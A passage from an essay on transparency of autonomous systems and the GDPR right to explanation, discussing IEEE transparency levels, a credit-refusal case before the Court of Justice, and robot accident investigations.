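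The standard defines five levels of transparency for each group, from minimally acceptable to stringent. According to IEEE's own account, *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, users need a simple way to understand what a system is doing and why, while investigators need to trace the internal processes that may have led to an accident. Designers can use the levels to specify a new system or to assess an existing one.

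Separate levels prevent a company from substituting one form of openness for another. A care robot that keeps a complete log but gives no spoken explanations could do well for investigators and badly for its patient. A robot with only the speech module might seem transparent to the patient but leave investigators without a log to examine. The paper demonstrates the method on fictional systems, so it doesn't show whether different assessors would give a real robot the same levels.

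A technical standard also cannot give the patient or an inspector a legal right to see the records. The GDPR, however, lets data protection authorities demand any information they need for their work, which could include a robot's log if it contained personal data.

### A clear account of an unfair refusal

The firm in the invented example might tell the applicant, "We refused you because people in your district often fail to pay their bills. You would have got the contract if you lived in the next district and your other data were the same." This explanation is short and clear, describes the procedure the firm actually applied, and shows her what would have changed the result. She may still object that she has always paid her bills and that the firm has judged her by her neighbours.

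The firm could reply that addresses help to predict who will pay. This might be true, but to justify refusing her, the firm would also have to show that a good prediction is a fair reason, and defend putting careful customers at a disadvantage because they live near careless ones. The right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* doesn't require the firm to do this. Nor does Article 86, which requires an explanation of the main elements of a decision but not proof that they are acceptable.

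The law does restrict the grounds for automated decisions in other ways. The GDPR generally prohibits basing them on certain sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. Where a company makes an automated decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, the person can also express their view, contest the result and demand that a human review the case. The explanation helps people use these protections. If CK learned that her sex had lowered her score, she could ask a court whether this was lawful discrimination, though a lawful criterion may still be unjust.

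Requiring a justification with every refusal would have some advantages. Companies would have to consider whether they could defend their criteria, and customers would not have to discover every objection themselves. CK's case, which concerned a contract for €10 a month, shows how much work the present system can leave to the person affected. More than five years passed between the first Austrian court's decision and the Court of Justice's ruling, and the Vienna court still had to apply that ruling.

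However, such a rule would encourage companies to attach a good-sounding reason to every refusal. A firm might write that it wants to protect customers from debts they cannot afford, when it had only calculated its own losses. It would be more useful to require the firm first to explain accurately how it made the decision, and then to defend its criteria if someone contests them before a body that can overturn the decision.

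The same division of work would suit investigations of robot accidents. The investigators in the warehouse trial recommended requiring workers to obey a senior manager's instruction to stop. They had learned from interviews that Paul ignored advice to stop, but they had to judge for themselves that safety mattered more than his freedom to carry on. If they examined the care robot and found the phone charge in its log, they would have to decide whether its owner was entitled to put a price on calling the doctor.
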